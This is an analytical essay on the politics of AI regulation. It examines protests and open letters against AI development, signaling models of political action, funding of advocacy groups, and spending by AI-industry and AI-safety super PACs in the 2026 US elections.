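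Leicht would rather keep international treaties and rules for the most powerful systems out of the spotlight for a while so that experts from both sides can reach a compromise. He suggests that both sides spend their political money encouraging politicians to talk about something else. He says the democratic objection to this worries him a great deal, but he answers that elected representatives are allowed to try to solve a problem during their terms, and the public can then judge their record.

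Representatives do have that right, but voters can judge only a record they have heard about. Leicht's plan would make them less likely to hear about it. The compromise would also be between companies and well-funded experts, neither of whom the public chose. His warning about what happens when a cause becomes popular is more convincing than his remedy.

### How a quiet majority can object

People who dislike what a senator says on their behalf can vote for someone else, but they have no such vote at the Future of Life Institute. The institute received an enormous gift of cryptocurrency in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum network, so it could keep operating for years even if most Americans came to disagree with it. Groups that depend on members have more reason to listen, but resignations show only what members think, because people who never joined can't resign.

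The public's silence doesn't show consent, because most people have probably never heard who is claiming to speak for them. Pollsters could test such a claim by naming a group, describing what it wants and asking respondents whether it speaks for them. Legislators provide another check, since activists have to persuade them and they have to face voters. Voters can't easily use the parties as a check on activists at the moment. The AP-NORC poll in the Los Angeles Times found that few Americans thought either major party had an advantage in handling AI.

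Industry groups have the same problem when they say what Americans want, and public opinion favors their position less than the activists' position. Their claim is stronger when they ask for a national law to replace state ones, since half of the voters in the AI Policy Institute survey wanted states to be able to regulate AI until Congress passed a law of its own. But those voters would probably expect the national law to contain some rules. A company's managers also answer to its shareholders, who are no better placed than donors to say what the public wants.

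Some activists have tried to give the public a formal say. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* gives the text of a statement organized by the Future of Life Institute. Its signers want superintelligence prohibited until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that companies can build it safely. They don't explain who would measure the buy-in or how much would be enough.

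The signers also ask for public support before the prohibition is lifted, but not before it is imposed. If Americans were evenly split, the prohibition would stay, even though they wouldn't have chosen to impose it. One could defend this by appealing to people's right not to be endangered without their consent, but that argument doesn't depend on what the majority wants.

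## What protests, petitions and open letters show

Telling a pollster that companies shouldn't build superintelligence takes little effort. Some people have gone further by marching, refusing food or signing letters that might annoy their employers. In *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action*, Lohmann (1993) worked out what a political leader can learn from people who go to this kind of trouble. Their actions show how much they care, as in Hill's model, but can also show what they know.

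### Why 500 protesters can matter more than 5,000

Suppose a health minister has to decide whether to suspend an AI system that hospitals use to choose which patients to treat first. Each nurse knows how the system has performed on her own ward, and marching against it would cost her a Saturday. What she does depends on her views as well as on what she has seen:

- A nurse who opposes all hospital AI marches even if the system works well on her ward.
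- A nurse who owns shares in the supplier stays home even if she has seen mistakes, and hopes the minister won't hear about them.
- A nurse who hardly minds either way stays home because the issue isn't worth a Saturday to her.
- A nurse who would keep a good system and scrap a bad one marches only if she has seen mistakes.

Lohmann calls people like the last nurse "activist moderates", and only their marching is informative. The minister can't pick them out of a crowd, so she estimates how many extremists would have come anyway, subtracts that number from the turnout, and changes the policy if the result is above some threshold.

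Suppose the minister thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the system makes serious mistakes. Then 5,000 people march against it, all from groups that have marched against every government computer project for ten years. They would have come whether or not the system worked, so she still thinks the chance is 20 percent.

The next week 500 nurses march, when she had expected about 50. She thinks a turnout that high has a 60 percent chance of happening if the system makes serious mistakes and a 5 percent chance if it doesn't. Her new estimate is:

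(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 75%

If the 500 nurses had joined the first march, she might have learned nothing from them, because a crowd of 5,500 would have looked like a good turnout by the usual groups.

In Lohmann's model, self-interested people also have a reason to act despite Olson's free-rider problem. If a nurse values getting rid of a bad system at £10,000, and there is a 1 in 200 chance that her presence will change the decision, marching is worth £50 to her, which might be enough to justify giving up a Saturday. In a huge march, her chance of changing the decision is far smaller, so she would need some other reason to go.

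Lohmann (1995), in *A Signaling Model of Competitive Political Pressures*, extended the idea to disputes where people can march for either side, and reported support for it from demonstrations over the 1991 Gulf War. In the model, the policymaker also learns from people who stay home. If she knows that one side finds it harder to organize, she should expect fewer marchers from that side and not mistake their absence for indifference. This matters for AI because people whose medical treatment would be delayed by a pause are unlikely to march against it.

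All of this requires the leader to know roughly how many people to expect, which is hard with a new movement. Activists also have a reason to look like newcomers, for example by putting the nurses at the front.

### How politicians react to a march

*Demonstrating Power* (Wouters and Walgrave, 2017) tested how politicians respond to protests. In spring 2015, researchers visited 269 Belgian politicians in their offices, including 12 ministers and six party leaders, and showed each of them two invented television reports about a march for better treatment of asylum-seekers. The researchers made 32 versions, varying four things that the sociologist Charles Tilly thought impress people in power: the size of the march, whether the marchers had a single message, whether they stayed peaceful and whether they planned to march again. They also varied how diverse the crowd was, but this had no clear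 effect.

After each report, the politicians rated from 0 to 10 how much the protest interested them, how much they agreed with it and how likely they were to act on it. The table shows the change in their average ratings.

| Feature of the march | Interest | Agreement | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | +0.35 | +0.28 | +0.44 |
| One clear message | +0.28 | +0.35 | +0.35 |
| Peaceful | No clear effect | +0.38 | No clear effect |
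| More marches planned | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

A march with all four features scored 6.4 on agreement, compared with 5.3 for a march with none of them. The politicians' own backgrounds mattered far more. Wouters and Walgrave estimated that the most sympathetic kind of politician would score 8.6 and the least sympathetic 2.4. They suggested that protests might have more influence on newer issues, where politicians' views are less fixed, and AI is probably one of those.

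The experiment didn't test Lohmann's idea as well as it could have. The small march had about 500 people, "much less" than expected, and the large one had over 5,000, "much more" than expected, so nobody can tell whether politicians responded to the size or to the surprise. A better test would include a march of 500 that was larger than expected and one of 5,000 that was smaller than expected.

Commitment is the feature closest to intensity, and it seems to have mattered least. But the only signs of commitment were another march planned for the following week and a man shaking his fist, while the uncommitted version showed a man smoking with his hands in his pockets. Politicians might react quite differently to a hunger striker. The politicians in the study also gave their ratings straight after watching, when it's easy to say they might ask a question in parliament.

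An impressive protest, unlike an election, doesn't give politicians a mandate. Leuschner (2024), who showed protest scenarios to 1,124 local politicians in Sweden, starts from this point. She therefore expected politicians to respond mostly to protesters they already agreed with, since that is easier to justify. Wouters and Walgrave found no such pattern in Belgium, where sympathetic and unsympathetic politicians responded about equally to a bigger or more united march.

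### Protests and votes in the 1960s

Protesters can also influence politicians indirectly, by changing what voters see on the news. *Agenda Seeding* (Wasow 2020) studies this effect in Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Civil rights organizers often marched in the morning so that film could reach New York in time for the evening news. They chose Selma, Alabama, partly because it was near Montgomery's television stations.

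Wasow compared the timing and location of protests with newspaper coverage, speeches in Congress, polls and county election results. Nonviolent protests drew more attention to civil rights, especially when police or vigilantes attacked the marchers. The share of Americans who named civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 5 percent in December 1962 to 48 percent in mid-1963, then fell almost as fast. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percent.

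Violence by protesters shifted coverage and public concern towards crime and disorder. Wasow used rainfall to estimate the effect on votes, because people are less likely to riot in the rain, and spring rain shouldn't otherwise change how anyone votes in November. He estimated that violent protests in 1968 moved 1.5 to 7.9 percent of white voters towards the Republicans, probably enough to make Richard Nixon president.

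That is a wide range. Rain also falls on whole regions at once, so wet counties may have differed from dry ones in other ways that affected the election. Wasow ran placebo tests to look for such problems. His broader finding, that peaceful and violent protests had opposite effects, doesn't depend on rainfall alone.

AI protests will probably have much less effect than the peaceful civil rights marches did. Television viewers in 1963 saw police attack people who were asking for rights that white Americans already had. Opponents of AI have no comparable pictures, because the harm they fear most hasn't happened.

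### How many people have marched about AI

Until recently, hardly anyone had protested about AI. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that two people came to PauseAI UK's first protest in 2023. In July 2025, about 25 people protested outside OpenAI's San Francisco office, according to the Greek news site Protagon, citing The Times of London.

On 28 February 2026, campaigners marched past technology companies' offices in London. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* put the crowd at about 300 at its peak, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer. In its press release, PauseAI (2026) reported more than 300 people and called the march the largest ever protest specifically about AI. PauseAI UK later wrote that around 300 had marched. Pull the Plug, which helped organize the march, counted 500 people over the whole day, including a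 discussion afterwards.

In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer remembered marching with "thousands of other people". This can't be right, because the organizers had an incentive to give a high number and claimed no more than 500.

Estimates for San Francisco vary too. The activist Michaël Trazzi said nearly 200 people joined a march he organized in March 2026. For his next big march, on 11 July, Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) reported about 400 people. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*, which relied on the San Francisco Chronicle, reported over 200. If the higher figure is right, the July march was bigger than the one in London in February.

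In September, tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days of an Anthropic researcher quitting and warning that AI could kill everyone, Foot reports. But Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted only about two dozen protesters on 17 September, and Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) said "dozens". The rally was on a Thursday and the July march was on a Saturday, so people who would give up a weekend afternoon may not have wanted to miss work.

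Campaigners in London marched to Downing Street on Saturday 21 November. Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) reports that hundreds came. PauseAI UK's attendance had been doubling about every seven months, and at that rate about 700 people would have marched. "Hundreds" could mean 700 or no increase from February's attendance of 300.

The Hollywood writers' strike of 2023 was far larger, with about 11,500 writers, but AI was only one of their complaints.

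### Who came and what they wanted

The leader in Lohmann's model would want to know how many of these people protest about many causes. One founder of Pull the Plug also co-founded Extinction Rebellion, the climate group. When Pull the Plug called another London march for 5 December, its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* invited people to join a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc. A politician could reasonably guess that many of them would have protested before, though some would surely be new to it.

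Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the sign-up page for a US-wide protest on Tuesday 20 October, listed 18 partner organizations. A politician would expect the Women's March and the Sunrise Movement, a climate group, to support a protest like this. National Nurses United's support is more interesting because its members work in hospitals that are starting to use AI and may have seen it make mistakes. But the union's listing as a partner doesn't show how many nurses walked out.

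The protesters also want different things. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) describes the October protest as a call for two different things, a freeze on rapid AI development and more thoughtful regulation by Congress. Trazzi's group formally demands only that the head of every major AI company promise to pause if all the others do. At its July march, though, people complained about rents, job losses and damage to the environment, and one sign read "Stop slop".

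Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI Global, told the London crowd in February that their differences should make people listen, because they had all concluded that AI should slow down. This is a good argument if they reached that conclusion independently. The Belgian experiment gives it little support, since politicians were less impressed when marchers had different messages, and they didn't seem to care how mixed the crowd was. However, the divided marchers in that experiment were partly demanding something else, peace in Syria, so the experiment didn't test how politicians respond to a crowd with many reasons for one demand.

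Most people who march over the risk of human extinction from AI don't have private information about that risk, so a politician can't learn much from them about how dangerous AI is. She may learn that some of her voters care enough about the issue to spend an afternoon protesting.

### What each act cost

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a member of the group StopAI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, and Trazzi held one outside Google DeepMind's office in London. Both gave up far more than anyone who marched for an afternoon. But Futurism's *Anti-AI Activist on Day Three of Hunger Strike Outside Anthropic's Headquarters* mentions that Reichstadter had once spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest a Supreme Court decision on abortion. His hunger strike is excellent evidence that he means what he says but weak evidence about anybody else, because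 a leader would expect someone with his history to act whatever happened.

Signing a public statement is much easier. The Statement on Superintelligence, organized by the Future of Life Institute, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. It had more than 850 signers when it came out in October 2025, according to a Romanian report, *Peste 850 de oameni de știință cer interzicerea dezvoltării superinteligenţei artificiale*. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Prince Harry. The total passed 100,000 within weeks, once anyone could add a name online. The first 850 signatures are stronger evidence than the later ones, because well-known people have reputations to lose and some of them know the subject.

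ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants to prevent superintelligence, has privately briefed British parliamentarians on its case. The Guardian reported that by December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians had backed ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. MPs who back it may have to defend their decision to voters or party leaders, while members of the House of Lords have no voters to answer to. The campaign shows that many politicians take the argument seriously after hearing it, but not that their constituents do.

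*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from AI company employees, had over 1,100 signers at its launch in July 2026. Signing a letter your employer may dislike is risky, but less so when a thousand colleagues sign it too. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a letter asking for protection for people who speak out, and six of them withheld their names.

Here are the acts in rough order of cost:

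| Act | Example | People | What each person gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger strike | Anthropic and Google DeepMind, 2025 | At least two | Food, and perhaps health |
| Employees' letter | *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Over 1,100 at launch | Some safety at work |
| Weekday protest | San Francisco, September 2026 | About two dozen | Part of a working day |
| Weekend march | London, February 2026 | About 300 at its peak | An afternoon |
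| Politician's support | ControlAI's campaign, by December 2025 | Over 100 | Possible trouble with voters or the party |
| Public figure's signature | Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Over 850 | Possible embarrassment |
| Online sign-up | PauseAI UK, September 2026 | Tens of thousands | A minute or two |

The order in the middle is debatable, because a famous engineer who could easily get another job risks less by signing a letter than a cleaner does by missing a shift to march.

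The employees' letter stands out because more employees signed it than joined any of the marches, even though they had more to lose by signing. They also know things that outsiders don't, such as how models behave in tests and whether managers listen to safety teams. If they signed because of what they had seen at work, they are the closest thing in the AI dispute to Lohmann's nurses. A legislator should still ask how many employees had the chance to sign and didn't, and how many of the signers were already worried about AI when they joined their companies.

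### Who pays

Some of the groups behind these campaigns have very rich donors. In 2021, Vitalik Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency then worth about $665 million. ControlAI's backers include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Coefficient Giving, a foundation called Open Philanthropy until 2025, has given hundreds of millions of dollars to work on AI risk. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

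Much of this money pays for research rather than campaigning. But Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was also funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays the salaries of fellows who work on AI and other technologies in congressional offices and federal agencies. A fellow in a senator's office can explain an idea over several months, while a marcher might appear only briefly on the evening news. The fellow's advice may be excellent, but the senator shouldn't mistake it for the views of her voters.

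The groups that organize marches have much less money. PauseAI UK was spending about £100,000 a year in early 2026, and Buterin's gift was several thousand times that amount.

Campaigners also buy attention. ControlAI has sponsored YouTube creators who make videos about superintelligence and send viewers to a page where they can write to their lawmakers. Campaigners can get press attention for free. PauseAI UK says that the Wall Street Journal, the Independent and MIT Technology Review all covered the February march, which is a lot of coverage for a march of 300 people. Both paid and free attention can make a movement look bigger than it is, though neither is dishonest.

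### Form letters and fake ones

Sending a ready-made message from an advocacy group takes a supporter about a minute, and congressional staff seem to take that into account. In surveys by the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that studies how Congress works, about nine in ten staff members said personal emails from constituents would have some influence on an undecided legislator, while only about half said so of form emails.

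Chatbots make it harder to tell form letters from individually written ones, because they can reword one letter in 10,000 different ways. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on Idaho's plan to change Medicaid, the public health insurance program for poorer Americans. They made up more than half of the 1,810 comments the government received. When Weiss asked people to tell his comments from real ones, they did no better than guessing. He then told the officials what he had done.

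In a 2020 experiment, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to some 7,000 American state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails and a language model wrote the rest. Legislators replied to about 17 percent of the students' emails and 15 percent of the model's, so evidently most legislators couldn't tell the difference or didn't mind, and newer models write far better.

People can also fake comments without AI. When American regulators asked for comments on internet rules in 2017, they received about 22 million. The New York attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign that produced 8.5 million of them, and one college student on the other side had submitted 7.7 million. Neither this case nor the experiments was about AI policy, but both sides of the AI dispute have people who could easily do the same.

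Officials can check whether messages are genuine by contacting a sample of the senders. Suppose a senator receives 20,000 messages about AI, and her staff reach 200 senders chosen at random. If 30 of them say they never wrote, about 15 percent of the messages are probably fake, give or take 5 points. Her staff could also ask those who did write whether they remember what they asked for.

### The charge that the support is manufactured

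*Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Welborn, 2026), published on the conservative site HotAir in September 2026, mocked a small AI protest. Custom T-shirts are poor evidence of a conspiracy, since anyone can order 25 of them for a few hundred dollars. A more serious version of the charge is that rich donors paid for the research institutes, videos and fellowships, that public worry followed, and that hardly anybody would be talking about extinction without the money.

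Campaigners can reply that real movements need money too. The sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald argued in 1977 that people in any society have plenty of grievances, and that forming a movement depends heavily on whether someone can supply an office, a staff and a telephone. If that's right, we should expect to find donors behind genuine movements as well as fake ones. Michael Bloomberg's money helped Moms Demand Action grow, but its members really did want stricter gun laws.

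A crowd can also be fake in a stronger sense, if people are paid to join it. In 2018 the New Orleans news site The Lens found that actors had received $60 each to attend public meetings and support a new power plant, and more if they spoke. The local electricity company, Entergy, had hired a public relations firm to find supporters, and a subcontractor paid the actors. The small turnout at the AI marches suggests that they weren't staged this way. An organizer with Buterin's money who was willing to pay for a crowd could have hired far more than the two dozen people who came on a Thursday morning.

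Donor influence does not easily explain most of the public's unease about AI, because people worry far more about jobs and human skills than about extinction, which the best-funded safety groups talk about most. Donors could be responsible for a larger share of the fear of superintelligence. Even so, a woman who watches a sponsored video, checks its claims and decides to march has a belief of her own. Advertisers and political parties also use paid messages to persuade voters, and the resulting votes still count.

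Researchers could hand questionnaires to randomly chosen people at the next march, asking whether someone else had paid for their journey, how they first heard about the issue, and what other protests they had joined in the past five years. The answers would fairly quickly expose a crowd that had been paid to attend. They would also give a politician the number of newcomers, which she needs to interpret the turnout as Lohmann suggests.

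Another way to test a group's support is to see whether its volunteers keep meeting after its funding ends. A group that disbands when it can no longer pay staff probably never had many supporters. In early 2026 PauseAI UK had funding only until the middle of the year, but it still brought hundreds of people to Downing Street in November. That would be good evidence of real support if no new donor had stepped in, and its accounts should show whether one did.

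## AI super PACs on both sides

A super PAC can start with a handful of rich donors, while the organizers of a march have to persuade hundreds of people to give up an afternoon. By the end of March 2026, the main committee of Leading the Future, the biggest group on the industry's side, had raised $75.54 million. That figure comes from Transformer's *Leading the Future* (2026), a tracker page based on Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings. Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife Anna gave $75 million of it, as much as 3.75 million people giving $20 each.

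Four donors still have only four votes. Their money has to change how other people vote, or how politicians behave.

### The crypto model

Leading the Future copied its methods from Fairshake, a network of super PACs funded by cryptocurrency companies and investors. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes the approach as collecting a huge sum, spending heavily against candidates who want stricter rules, and supporting friendly or potentially friendly candidates in both parties. The two networks share a strategist, Josh Vlasto.

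In 2024 Fairshake spent over $40 million against Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, and he lost. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, quotes Brian Armstrong, who runs the crypto company Coinbase, boasting that year that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". Donald Trump carried Ohio by 11 points in the same election, so Brown might have lost anyway. But other legislators couldn't be sure of that, and they had to consider the risk to their own seats.

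Suppose a network has $80 million and needs $8 million to campaign against one member of Congress. It can afford ten targets. If 200 members are thinking of supporting a bill that the network opposes, each has a 5 percent chance of becoming a target. If an attack would lower a member's chance of re-election by 20 points, supporting the bill lowers it by 1 point on average. That's a small risk, but it may be enough to deter her if few voters would reward her for supporting the bill. And if all 200 back down, the network keeps its $80 million, so its influence can be greater than its spending suggests.

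White made a similar point about AI money in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). She thought one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, and that the groups mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates.

Money also goes further in primaries, where each party's voters choose its candidate and turnout is usually low. Suppose 300,000 people vote in a safe district in November, but only 60,000 vote in the dominant party's primary, which effectively decides who wins the seat. A 4-point lead is 12,000 votes in November but only 2,400 in the primary, where 1,200 voters switching candidates would erase it. Primary voters also can't choose by party label, because the candidates all belong to the same party.

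The advertisements often have little to do with AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes one that called Chris Gober, a Republican running for Congress in Texas, a "MAGA warrior" and a "Trump conservative". The advertisement mentioned technology investment as a way to "defeat China" but didn't refer to AI explicitly. American Mission, part of Leading the Future, spent about $372,000 on it, and Gober won his primary. News Times (2026) describes similarly generic advertisements on both sides from committees with names like Jobs and Democracy PAC.

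Leaving AI out of advertisements makes sense for a group whose position is unpopular, since an advertisement promising fewer AI rules might help the other candidate. Groups that want more rules have less reason to avoid the subject, but they know that most voters rank other issues higher. The National Rifle Association told gun owners how politicians had voted on guns, whereas an AI group can sway people who have never thought about AI policy, so its victories don't show that voters agree with it.

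### Who is spending

Fortune (2025) reported that Greg Brockman and the firm Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future in August 2025 and planned to spend $100 million supporting AI-friendly politicians. The group wants a single set of national AI rules that would override stronger state laws. One committee, Think Big, focuses on Democratic candidates, and another, American Mission, focuses on Republicans. Building the Future, which supports data centers, began advertising in mid-October 2026. The network also has a nonprofit, Build American AI, which campaigns on issues and doesn't have to name its donors.

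The network announced much bigger sums than its main committee reported to the FEC. In April 2026 it said it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), while NDTV Profit describes $140 million as the amount "committed". Donors may not have paid everything they pledged, and some of the money may have gone to the nonprofit. A politician deciding whether to oppose the network would probably have heard the larger number.

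Meta has its own committees. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an anonymous tracker, lists one for state races in Texas, one for Illinois, and two dormant committees with $65 million between them. Meta's committees had spent only $1.9 million when the tracker recorded them, so the company has mainly shown that it is able to spend.

Public First is on the other side, led by two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart. It supports limits on exports of advanced chips and transparency rules for developers of the most powerful systems, and it opposes overriding state laws without adequate federal safeguards. Like its rival, it has a committee for Democratic candidates (Jobs and Democracy PAC), one for Republicans (Defending Our Values PAC) and a nonprofit, Public First Action, that doesn't have to name its donors.

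Anthropic gave the nonprofit Public First Action $20 million in February 2026. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported at the end of June that the company hadn't given any more. Scripps News later reported that Anthropic had given half of the $80 million the group says it has raised, which would mean it gave about another $20 million over the summer.

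Anthropic stipulated that Public First Action couldn't spend its gift on elections, but this restriction has limited effect. If a nonprofit wants to spend $20 million on public education and $20 million on elections, a gift that covers the education spending lets it use its other donors' money for elections. By the end of September, Public First Action had supplied about three-quarters of Jobs and Democracy PAC's $20.74 million (Transformer, *Jobs and Democracy PAC*, 2026) and 94 percent of Defending Our Values PAC's $8.41 million (Transformer, *Defending Our Values PAC*, 2026). The public doesn't know who most of the original donors were.

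Some people at Anthropic gave directly to the super PACs, and those gifts are public. Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page on White's tracker, lists about $3.15 million from these donors, including $1 million from chief executive Dario Amodei and $999,900 from Peter Lofgren, a member of the technical staff.

Guardrails Alliance, which also wants stricter rules, comes closer to a popular movement. The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026) reports that it launched in June with money from technology workers, labor unions and parents. Its founders, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, are experienced Democratic operatives. The group had about $5 million and hoped to raise $15 million.

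Among the smaller groups, You Can Push Back mainly supports AI regulation and spent $977,000 backing Manny Rutinel in his Colorado primary. The crypto billionaire Chris Larsen funds it. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, bought an advertisement in Kansas that promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it "for their benefit".

### What the filings show

After the election, NDTV Profit reported that Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million and that Public First had spent more than $63 million by its own count. Both figures are well above what the networks reported to the FEC as independent expenditures, which are payments for messages urging a vote for or against a named federal candidate.

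| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending in press reports | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Independent expenditures in FEC filings | About $37.3 million | About $26.4 million |
| Gap | About $17 million | About $37 million |
| Backed candidates who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The first figure from filings comes from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, and the second sums Transformer's totals for Public First's two party committees on 1 December. The gaps between the filings and the press totals don't mean that anyone lied. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds's campaign for governor of Florida, and the FEC doesn't cover state races. Public First passed $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener in California. Staff, polling and issue advertisements also cost money. But the press totals are hard to check, Public First's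 more so than Leading the Future's.

The filings don't always show where the money ended up, either. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes a complaint the watchdog filed with the FEC in May. The group alleges that Think Big and American Mission each hid who did their work by paying virtually all their money to a single company set up shortly after the committee was.

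### Why win rates mislead

Leading the Future's candidates won 85 percent of the time and Public First's won 59 percent, but these win rates don't establish that Leading the Future was better at winning elections.

Suppose a network supports 40 candidates who each have a 98 percent chance of winning and eight who each have a 50 percent chance. It can expect about 43 wins out of 48, or 90 percent, even if its money does nothing. If its money raises the chances of the eight close candidates from 50 to 60 percent, which would be a large effect, it can expect 44 wins, or 92 percent. A network that gave the same help to 17 candidates in even races could expect to win about ten of them, or 60 percent.

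Candidates backed by Public First won ten of 17 races, but not all of those races were evenly matched, so the record isn't evidence that the group's money worked. Measuring its effect would require knowing each candidate's chances before the money arrived.

In 2024, the crypto advocacy group Stand With Crypto endorsed 39 candidates, 27 of whom already had at least a 90 percent chance of winning. White calls supporting near-certain winners a "back the winners" strategy, and thinks crypto groups use it to buy or reward loyalty as well as to improve their records.

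Both networks supported Kevin Hern, a Republican running for the Senate in Oklahoma. Fox News called him the frontrunner in his primary and noted that he also had Trump's support, so it is hard to see what either network proved by helping him.

Candidates who win with a super PAC's support may still disagree with its donors afterwards. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the biggest beneficiaries of Leading the Future's money, told reporters that he wanted "federal guardrails" and that AI "could also destroy our kids". Donalds publicly supported state AI rules that the network's donors oppose.

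### The Alex Bores primary

Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, was the only candidate Leading the Future spent money to defeat. He was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, a state law requiring big AI developers to disclose their safety protocols. In 2026 he ran for Congress in New York's 12th district, a wealthy, safely Democratic part of Manhattan where Jerry Nadler was retiring after more than 30 years in the House. Bores proposed independent safety tests for the most powerful systems, a possible kill switch, and a tax on AI companies to pay people who lost their jobs.

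Think Big spent $8.16 million against Alex Bores, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026). Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $15.03 million for him. Guardrails Alliance had put in $250,000 by the week before the vote, and another committee supporting him had taken $3.5 million from a crypto billionaire. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* puts the total from AI groups at over $27 million.

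The attack advertisements criticized Bores for working at Palantir, a software company with large government contracts, and for taking donations from its employees. They didn't argue against safety tests. Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir, is one of Leading the Future's backers. Other advertisements attacked Bores for the help he got from rival super PACs. The Next Web describes one of Bores's own advertisements that did concern AI, featuring a couple who say their teenage son, Adam Raine, took his own life after talking with ChatGPT for months.

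On 23 June Bores lost to another Assembly member, Micah Lasher, by about 39 percent to 35. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, received 10.8 percent, according to Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is “the Fight of Our Time”*.

Bores might have lost because of Leading the Future's spending. The group's advertisements would account for the whole margin if they moved just two in every hundred voters from Bores to Lasher.

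But Lasher was the favorite from the start. He had worked for Nadler, and both Nadler and Governor Kathy Hochul endorsed him. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg also endorsed him and put at least $10 million toward electing him. Including Think Big's $8 million, about $18 million in outside spending favored Lasher and about $19 million favored Bores. The two sides' money may well have cancelled out, leaving the better-connected candidate to win as expected.

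A third possibility is that the attacks helped Bores by making him famous. They gave him a good story, that billionaires were trying to stop him, and he told it constantly. He later told Sledge that his opponents' spending "served to elevate the issue of AI". Bores had an interest in saying so, but he was an assemblyman opposed by much of the party establishment, and he came within about four points of winning.

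These explanations can all be partly true, and one race can't show how much each mattered. The result wasn't a vote against AI regulation, because Lasher campaigned on AI safety too. In his victory speech, he told both AI companies that he wouldn't take his cues from either.

The race was an ambiguous warning to other legislators, who could conclude that supporting AI rules brings $8 million of attacks or that it brings $15 million of help. A week later, Public First Action said its fundraising had increased because of anger at Leading the Future's spending. Fairshake faced no rival this well funded when it opposed Brown in 2024.

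### Stepping back from the general election

Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries and then largely stopped spending. Just before the election, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to competitive general election races. HR NEWS (2026), summarizing his figures, reports that by 26 October Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and Public First only $1.1 million, although Leading the Future still had $34 million in the bank.

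Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate money in politics, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people hated data centers. That may be part of the reason, but a network that mostly wants friendly lawmakers, whichever party controls Congress, has always had good reasons to spend early. According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which relies on a TechCrunch report, Leading the Future thought primaries were a better place to make candidates known and shape their views on AI.

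In the largest general election effort by AI super PACs, American Mission and Building the Future supported Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline." *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts the two committees' spending at $4.8 million. White reported $4.1 million the morning after the election, and Citation Needed's tracker lists $5.2 million. The figures probably differ because committees kept filing reports, and because some totals include Graham's primary runoff and others may not.

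The $5 million of AI money wasn't enough to save Graham, but Democrats did well across the country that night, so her loss doesn't show that the money hurt her. Fairshake did even worse in Ohio, where Brown returned to the Senate despite $64 million of crypto spending against him, so his example is now much less frightening.

### What campaign money buys

The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman have run or reviewed many of the best experiments on this question. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), they combined 49 field experiments in which campaigns contacted some randomly chosen voters and not others. Their best estimate of the average effect on voters' choice of candidate in a general election was zero. They had less evidence on television and online advertising than on canvassing, phone calls and mail, but their best guess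 for advertising was also zero.

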